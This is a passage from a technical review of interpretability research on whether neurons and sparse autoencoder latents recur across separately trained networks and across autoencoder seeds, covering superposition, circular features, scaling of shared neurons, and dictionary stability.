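Theory gives some reason to expect differences between separately trained networks. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, roughly the share of a dimension that the network devotes to it, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, the best solution often gives a feature either a full dimension or nothing, depending on how much the feature reduces the error. Two training runs should then both represent the most useful features, but if many others are about equally useful, each run may represent a different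 selection of them.

If two runs each represent a random 100 of 1,000 equally useful features, with one neuron per feature, then on average 10 neurons in each run will have a perfect match in the other, and 90 will have none. There is no superposition in this case, and an autoencoder can't find features in a run that doesn't represent them.

**Features with no preferred axes.** *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that some features need at least two directions, rather than the one that the standard picture assumes. The paper calls a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that are independent or that never occur together. The researchers found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that represent the days of the week and the months of the year. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and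 found evidence that these models use them to calculate with days and months.

A circle has no natural starting point, so two runs could represent the same circle at different angles. Suppose two neurons in one run give the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and two neurons in the other give the coordinates after a turn by an angle $\varphi$. Each neuron then correlates with those in the other run at $\cos\varphi$ or $\sin\varphi$, apart from sign. The worst case is a turn of 45 degrees, where each neuron's best match still has a correlation of 0.71 in size. A circle by itself therefore can't explain neurons whose best match is below 0.5. If each run uses one neuron per dimension, that would take a feature with at least five dimensions.

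Circles could, however, help explain why latents predicted each other poorly. A sparse autoencoder has to cover a circle with several latents, each for one stretch. If the activity falls at seven separate points, one for each day of the week, two autoencoders may well divide the circle into the same seven stretches. If the activity varies continuously around the circle, the boundaries between stretches are arbitrary, so the latents of two runs needn't match even though both runs contain the same circle.

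In a September 2026 review of the field, Shi and colleagues list rotation, redundancy from noise in training, and superposition as competing explanations of polysemantic neurons. They note that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

### Shared neurons in larger networks

If a shortage of neurons causes the mismatch, the size of the network should matter. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's most correlated neuron, which they call Rosetta neurons.

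The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matched pairs, and the number of pairs did not grow systematically with size. Rosetta neurons were also more selective in larger models, while the other neurons stayed unselective.

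Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. Rank the features by importance and let feature $r$ have importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Its isolation $s_r$ compares how much of the variance in the neuron most aligned with the feature comes from that feature and how much from others. A network with $N$ neurons then solves

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

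where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The solution is $s_r=(r_0/r)^\beta-1$ for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest, which stay mixed together. The cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a neuron recurs across models only when its main feature is isolated enough, the number of recurring neurons grows at the same rate, which is slower than $N$. The features above the cutoff also become more isolated as the network grows, in line with the rising selectivity.

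The model gives a coherent account of why a few neurons match well and most don't. But it assumes superposition at every size, so it can't be evidence that superposition occurs. The growth rate is also a weak test of the model, because any exponent between 0 and 1 fits some value of $\beta$. The observed exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, which could be tested against an independent estimate of how quickly importance falls off.

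The models in each pair also differ in design and often in training data, and two neurons can be each other's best match with only a modest correlation. Comparisons between seeds of the same model give less clear evidence that the share of universal neurons declines with size. The share was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but it was just as low in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

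### The missing experiment

Larger language models probably learn more features than smaller ones, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when the same features get more room. Brown and colleagues' widened ResNet20s are a better test because they all learned from the same images. Their neurons matched no better as width grew, which is some evidence against the idea that neurons go unmatched simply because networks have too few of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the wider networks may have learned more features from the same images. Training also may not have favored giving each feature its own neuron, even if there was enough room.

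A direct test would use artificial data with known features, and would train several seeds at each width while keeping the features fixed. At every width, it would compare the runs by their neurons, their spans and their latents. The explanations predict different results as the layer gets wider:

| Explanation | Neurons | Spans | Latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superposition | improve only if features get their own neurons | improve, and match fully once there is room for every feature | match well as soon as the features are recoverable |
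| Rotation | get worse, because each neuron mixes more directions | match at every width | match at every width |
| Chance sharing | improve, even beyond one neuron per feature | improve, even beyond one neuron per feature | match well if the features are rare |
| Features in one run only | improve as both runs find room for the same features | improve | improve |
| Multidimensional features | change little | match at every width | may fail to match at any width |

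Varying how often features occur, at a fixed width, would further help to distinguish superposition from a rotation. When features were common, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues represented only the most important ones, without overlap. If superposition causes the mismatch, the neurons of two runs should span more similar subspaces when features are common than when they are rare, provided that some features are clearly more important than others. If a rotation causes it, how often features occur should not affect the similarity.

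Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Liu and colleagues varied the width of toy networks with 1,024 fixed features and compared spans and latents, but not single neurons. Longon and colleagues compared all three in their toy networks, but used one pair of runs at each of three widths and a single feature frequency. Both sets of networks only had to compress and reconstruct a list of features. A method that Shi and colleagues attribute to Kong and colleagues (2026) might be useful for real tasks. It splits neurons into several sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights, which made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy. Repeating it across seeds would test whether the neurons also match better.

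*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) measured how many neurons respond to a single feature as network width and feature frequency varied, but not whether those neurons recur across runs. Wider networks had more such neurons, but the proportion of such neurons was highest when there was one neuron per feature. As features became more common, the networks shifted smoothly from mostly single-feature neurons to almost none. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since common features discourage superposition. Someone who tracked only single neurons could therefore easily mistake a change in how the network mixes its features for a change in superposition.

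## Whether the extracted features recur across training runs

Latents could replace neurons as the unit of comparison if they recur across training runs more reliably than neurons do. This is hard to test because a sparse autoencoder is also trained from random weights, so two sets of latents may differ because the networks differ or only because the autoencoders do.

### Training and matching

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity $h$ on one input and computes

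$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, which is never negative, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, a list with one entry for each coordinate of the layer. Training brings $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping most latents at zero. A ReLU autoencoder does this with a penalty on the total strength, so it minimises

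$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i.$$

A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty, because it keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to match latents between two autoencoders before comparing them. If both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same network, their decoder directions use the same coordinates, and researchers usually match latents by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

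This cosine is meaningless between two networks because their coordinates don't correspond. The simplest alternative is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the latents' activations, as is done for neurons.

### One network or two

Training two autoencoders on the same network tests whether the method finds the same features each time, while training one autoencoder on each of two networks tests at the same time whether the networks share features. The results of these two experiments are easy to confuse.

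The share of latents that recur within a single network is not comparable with the few per cent of GPT-2's neurons that recur between networks, because every neuron within a single network trivially matches itself.

The autoencoders' own errors lower the match between two networks' latents, so not every mismatch reflects a difference between the networks. A researcher needs to know the match within one network to know how high the match between two networks could be.

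### Latents from two separately trained transformers

The best-known comparison between networks, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, at Anthropic, trained two one-layer transformers with the same design and training text but different random seeds. Each transformer had 512 ReLU neurons. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with 4,096 latents on each set of neurons, using 8 billion samples of activity.

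The median correlation between a latent in the first network and the most correlated latent in the second was 0.72. The same procedure applied to neurons gave a median of 0.46. The typical best match therefore explains about 52% of the variance for a latent and 21% for a neuron.

This favours latents, but the comparison is uneven because each latent has 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron only 512. If the matches were due to chance alone and the correlations were normally distributed, the best of 4,096 would be about 20% higher than the best of 512. That would raise 0.46 to about 0.55, so the number of candidates probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Several latents could also share the same partner.

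Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weaker matches may arise because the autoencoders split the same features differently or because the transformers learned different features. Training a second autoencoder on the first transformer would have helped to separate these explanations. Without that comparison, the median correlation of 0.72 could still come from two networks that share all their features. If each autoencoder recovered the features with a correlation of 0.85, independent errors alone would lower the correlation between matched features to about 0.72.

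They also compared how much each latent raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token. A latent that responds to Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 with its partner in activation but only 0.23 in these effects. Most of the disagreement concerned tokens that were already very unlikely. When the researchers weighted the effects by the tokens that actually came next, the two kinds of similarity agreed well. Two matched latents can therefore respond to similar inputs and still differ in much of what they add to the output, although the difference may hardly matter.

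Later evidence on separately trained networks is less direct. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) compared vision networks and found that latents mostly matched better than neurons, but not in an intermediate ResNet layer. *PhysSAE* (2026) varied the seeds of both the autoencoders and the networks, which were small and solved physical equations. Directions from three autoencoders trained on the same network matched poorly, with a mean cosine of about 0.35. A summary measure of causal localisation was stable across networks with different seeds, but such a measure can be stable even if no individual latent recurs.

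The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* claims that the latents of two separately trained transformers agree up to a rotation that looks random. That is plausible for a layer without privileged axes, such as the residual stream, and would mean that a direction from one network must be rotated before it can be used to steer the other. However, the post also says that *Towards Monosemanticity* and other papers report decoder cosines above 0.9 between such networks. A random rotation would make the raw cosines close to zero, and the comparison by Bricken and colleagues described above used activations rather than decoder cosines.

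### One dictionary for several networks

Another approach trains a single list of latents on several networks at once, so no matching is needed. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives each network its own decoder and requires the same latents to reconstruct the activity of every network. Crosscoders similarly use one list of latents for several layers or models. A latent counts as shared if it has a substantial decoder direction in more than one network.

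The weakness is that joint training rewards shared latents even when the networks' features differ. Suppose network A has a feature that is present on 1% of inputs, and network B has a different feature that is also present on 1%. Both have strength 1, and they occur together on a fraction $c$ of the inputs that contain either one's feature. More precisely, let $c$ be the share of A's occurrences that coincide with B's. If the dictionary has room for one more latent, there are two options:

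- A latent for A's feature alone removes an average squared error of 0.01.
- A joint latent that is active when both features are present removes $0.01c$ from each network, or $0.02c$ in total.

The joint latent is better whenever $c$ exceeds one half. At that threshold, the two features correlate at only about 0.5. Separate autoencoders could reveal this moderate correlation, while the joint dictionary would contain one shared latent.

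A joint dictionary can therefore show that two networks have related features, but the number of shared latents may be too high. One useful control would be to also train a separate autoencoder on each network and check whether each joint latent has a close counterpart in both. Another would be to count the shared latents when one of the networks is untrained.

### Two autoencoders on the same network

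Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the extraction method alone in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers matched the latents one-to-one twice, first by their decoder directions and then by their encoder directions, which are the weights that detect each latent. They called a latent shared if it met two conditions:

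1. Both matchings gave it the same partner.
2. Its cosine with that partner was at least 0.7 in both.

By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the share was 30%.

These figures are low but above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given latent among 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. So the autoencoders find many of the same directions, but more than half the latents fail the test.

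Some latents are much more likely to recur than others. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders, for a total of nine, and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in each of the other autoencoders, independently of the rest, only about 1% would have no counterpart, so there must be a group of latents that rarely recur.

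Many of those latents still seem meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. A latent with an accurate description therefore may not recur, although descriptions were on average more accurate for latents that appeared in more of the autoencoders.

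The overlap fell with more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up a layer's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They counted a latent as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders.

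That average is also the share of latents that two of these autoencoders would be expected to share. It is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but this rule is more lenient because it ignores the encoder. These dictionaries are also half the size and come from a different part of a different network.

About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the autoencoders, and 8% to 10% recurred in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents tended to respond to details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

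Longer training didn't eliminate the problem. With ten times the usual amount of data, about 8% of the latents were still unstable.

Matched latents with a high cosine similarity don't always have the same effect on the model's output either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched latents in the vision model DINOv2 by comparing how the output changes when each is removed. The share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

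### Whether there is one right dictionary

The hope behind much of this work is that a good enough autoencoder would find the network's real features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say such features would have to form a canonical set, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Paulo and Belrose's experiment bears on uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders of different sizes on the same network.

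To test whether a smaller autoencoder's dictionary was complete, researchers added latents to it from a larger autoencoder. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. When it did, the latent must have carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The researchers used GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents and found such new latents at each increase in size they examined.

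The researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder described those 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones, with about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

They suggest that the preference for few active latents causes this. A layer might represent three colours and three shapes, for example. An autoencoder with six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, but it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. With nine latents, it can give one to each combination and needs only one active latent. The second dictionary is sparser, but it has no single latent for "blue" or "square".

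This is good evidence that a larger dictionary doesn't simply uncover more of a fixed list of features. The evidence that latents aren't atomic is less complete, because the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A large part of a typical latent was therefore not a combination of the more basic ones. The network might also use a direction as a whole even if that direction can be written as a sum.

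The experiment didn't vary the seed, but it suggests one reason different seeds might produce different features. If many dictionaries describe the same activity about equally well, some built from parts and others from combinations, the random starting weights may determine which one training produces.

### More stable dictionaries

Some researchers think the instability comes from how people train autoencoders. Ordinary autoencoders can place a decoder direction anywhere, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found in tests on vision models that small changes to the data could greatly alter the dictionary. The paper's method reduced this problem by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activity vectors from real inputs, with no negative weights. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on a language model but couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

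Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency should be a standard test for autoencoders and that high consistency is achievable. They match the features of two dictionaries one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. The average was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M's residual stream.

An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recur, but the paper also sorts the pairs by cosine, which allows a rough estimate of how many reached 0.7. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most about 83% can have reached 0.7. Roughly half or more must have reached it for the average to be 0.80. That share is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but not necessarily by much.

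Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve rather than a typical score. Latents that were active more often matched better, with average cosines rising from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with higher cosines had more similar descriptions.

In their experiments on artificial data, autoencoders could recover the true features well and still differ from one another. With 80 true features and 160 latents, an autoencoder's best matches to the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two autoencoders matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed different ways of covering the same features. With 800 features and 80 latents, there wasn't room for every feature, and the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Some instability is therefore likely unless the dictionary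 happens to be about the right size, and nobody knows that size for a real network.

The studies disagree about which kind of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK was among the best and ReLU did worse, while the other two groups found the reverse, possibly because Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders had many latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out collapsed latents, so studies can differ in how they treat such latents.

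Gerasimov and colleagues' measurements also show why the comparison depends on what one holds fixed. All of these autoencoders have 16,384 latents and describe the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
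| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At about the same reconstruction quality, ReLU is more stable than TopK but uses nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, reconstructs as well as the larger TopK autoencoder and is more stable, but uses slightly more active latents.

A simple case suggests why TopK might be less stable. Suppose two latents are always active together. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so any pair of directions in the same plane works equally well, provided that neither strength has to become negative. The ReLU penalty depends on the total strength, which is lowest for the narrowest pair of directions that still encloses all the activity, so the penalty singles out one pair. This explanation is inferred from the two training objectives, and none of these groups has tested it.

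Gerasimov and colleagues also made a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents of several autoencoders, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief extra training, it reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, though some latents became less stable again. Because the method selects latents for their stability, it doesn't show that a single training run can find them without that selection.

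Stability alone also can't show that latents are the network's real features. The principal directions of a layer's activity come out the same every time, yet nobody takes this as proof that they are features. Gerasimov and colleagues provide a stronger reason to take stable latents seriously. When they ran a control on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stability disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. The stable latents must therefore depend on something that GPT-2 learned.

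### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

If a group of latents changes from one autoencoder to the next but always spans the same subspace, researchers would have to choose between individual latent directions and the subspace they span, just as they do with neurons.

Latents can be mixed less freely than the outputs of a layer. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the only exact symmetries of a sparse autoencoder are reordering its latents and multiplying them by positive numbers. A general rotation would make the latents less sparse. But a group of latents that are active together can still have approximate symmetries, as in the TopK example.

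Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable latents of different autoencoders lie in a shared subspace. They took the decoder directions of the unstable latents in each autoencoder and computed their effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to weak ones. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. They then found the strongest directions of this subspace in one autoencoder and measured how much of the unstable latents in another lay within it. The subspace transferred well, and they concluded that the autoencoders learn different axes within a shared subspace.

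This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an effective rank of 59% corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size contains, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length. Both autoencoders also learned from the activity of the same network, so their directions are likely to concentrate in the same parts of the space. A useful baseline would measure how well an equally large subspace from the stable latents captures the unstable ones. The paper gives a random baseline only for its artificial data.

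A second test is more convincing. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell whether a latent was unstable from its decoder direction alone, then applied it to another autoencoder. It worked almost as well there as on the original. Its F1 score was around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. F1 combines the share of unstable latents the classifier found with the share of latents it labelled unstable that actually were. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region, though this doesn't show that they span it in the same way each time.

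To show how instability could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activity with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The generic features recurred in nearly every autoencoder, but those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

However, different axes within the plane can't be the whole explanation. Two latents have a cosine of at least 0.7 if they are within 45.6 degrees of each other. If each autoencoder had 20 latents in the plane at random angles, more than 99% of them would have a match that close. So the autoencoders must have had only a few latents in the plane, or many of those latents must have had large components outside it. The artificial example therefore shows imperfect recovery as well as an arbitrary choice of axes.

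All these subspace tests compare autoencoders trained on the same activations. Testing whether the subspaces recur across separately trained networks would require a different measure, such as how well the activations of unstable latents in one network predict those in another on new inputs. Running the same test on stable latents, and on random groups of latents with similar activity, would show whether the unstable latents share more than expected.
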